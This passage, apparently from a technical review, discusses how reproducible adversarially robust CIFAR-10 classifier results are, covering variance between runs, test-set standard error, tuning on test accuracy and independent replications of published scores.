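The results of Huang and colleagues suggest that robust accuracy varies little between runs. Over three runs of each main CIFAR-10 configuration with alignment, its standard deviation was between 0.03 and 0.20 points. The smallest was for a WRN-28-10 trained for 2,400 epochs, so longer training doesn't seem to make the results less stable. The whole project took an estimated 6,000 GPU-hours, including evaluations and early experiments. A well-equipped group can therefore repeat runs, at least with smaller networks.

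The limited size of the test set adds a separate uncertainty. With 10,000 images and a robust accuracy of 70%, the standard error is about 0.46 points, even if training gives the same classifier every time. This error matters more when predicting accuracy on new photographs than when comparing two classifiers on the same test images, because many of the same images are difficult for both.

Wang and colleagues seem to have chosen settings such as β and label smoothing by test accuracy, not by accuracy on their held-out images, which could make their results look slightly better than they are. The effect is probably only a few tenths of a point, since most of the settings they compared gave similar scores. It can't explain the gains of several points from generated images.

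### Independent checks of the recipe

Several groups have come close to the published WRN-28-10 scores, though not with exact reruns. Nieth and colleagues came within 0.22 points using one million randomly chosen images, and Cui and co-authors scored 0.44 points higher with a modified loss. The original score therefore probably wasn't due to luck or an unpublished detail.

The baselines in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* are less useful as a check, because Huang and colleagues mostly took them from earlier papers or tested released classifiers. Their CIFAR-100 baseline may be an exception, with 68.34% clean and 35.72% robust accuracy, compared with 68.06% and 35.65% in the original paper. Clean accuracy involves no attack, so it should barely change when the same weights are tested again. The 0.28-point difference therefore probably means that the results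 come from separate training runs, which would make this a successful replication, whoever did the second run.

Some departures from the intended procedure seem harmless. In the scaling-law experiments of Bartoldson and colleagues, a time limit interrupted training every 12 hours. When a run resumed, the program shuffled the images again, so some appeared more than once. This made no notable difference compared with a run that kept its original order. Batches of 2,048 also don't divide 50,000 images evenly, so each "epoch" contains 51,200 images and training is slightly longer than the number of epochs implies.

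Debenedetti and colleagues fell 3.7 points short of Gowal's result with the same settings. That gap is about 30 times the standard deviation between runs of the later EDM recipe, so chance can't plausibly explain it. Other details evidently matter a great deal, and published settings are not always enough to reproduce a score. A group testing a new method should therefore first train the baseline with its own code. Otherwise, a difference between two programs could easily look like an improvement from the method.
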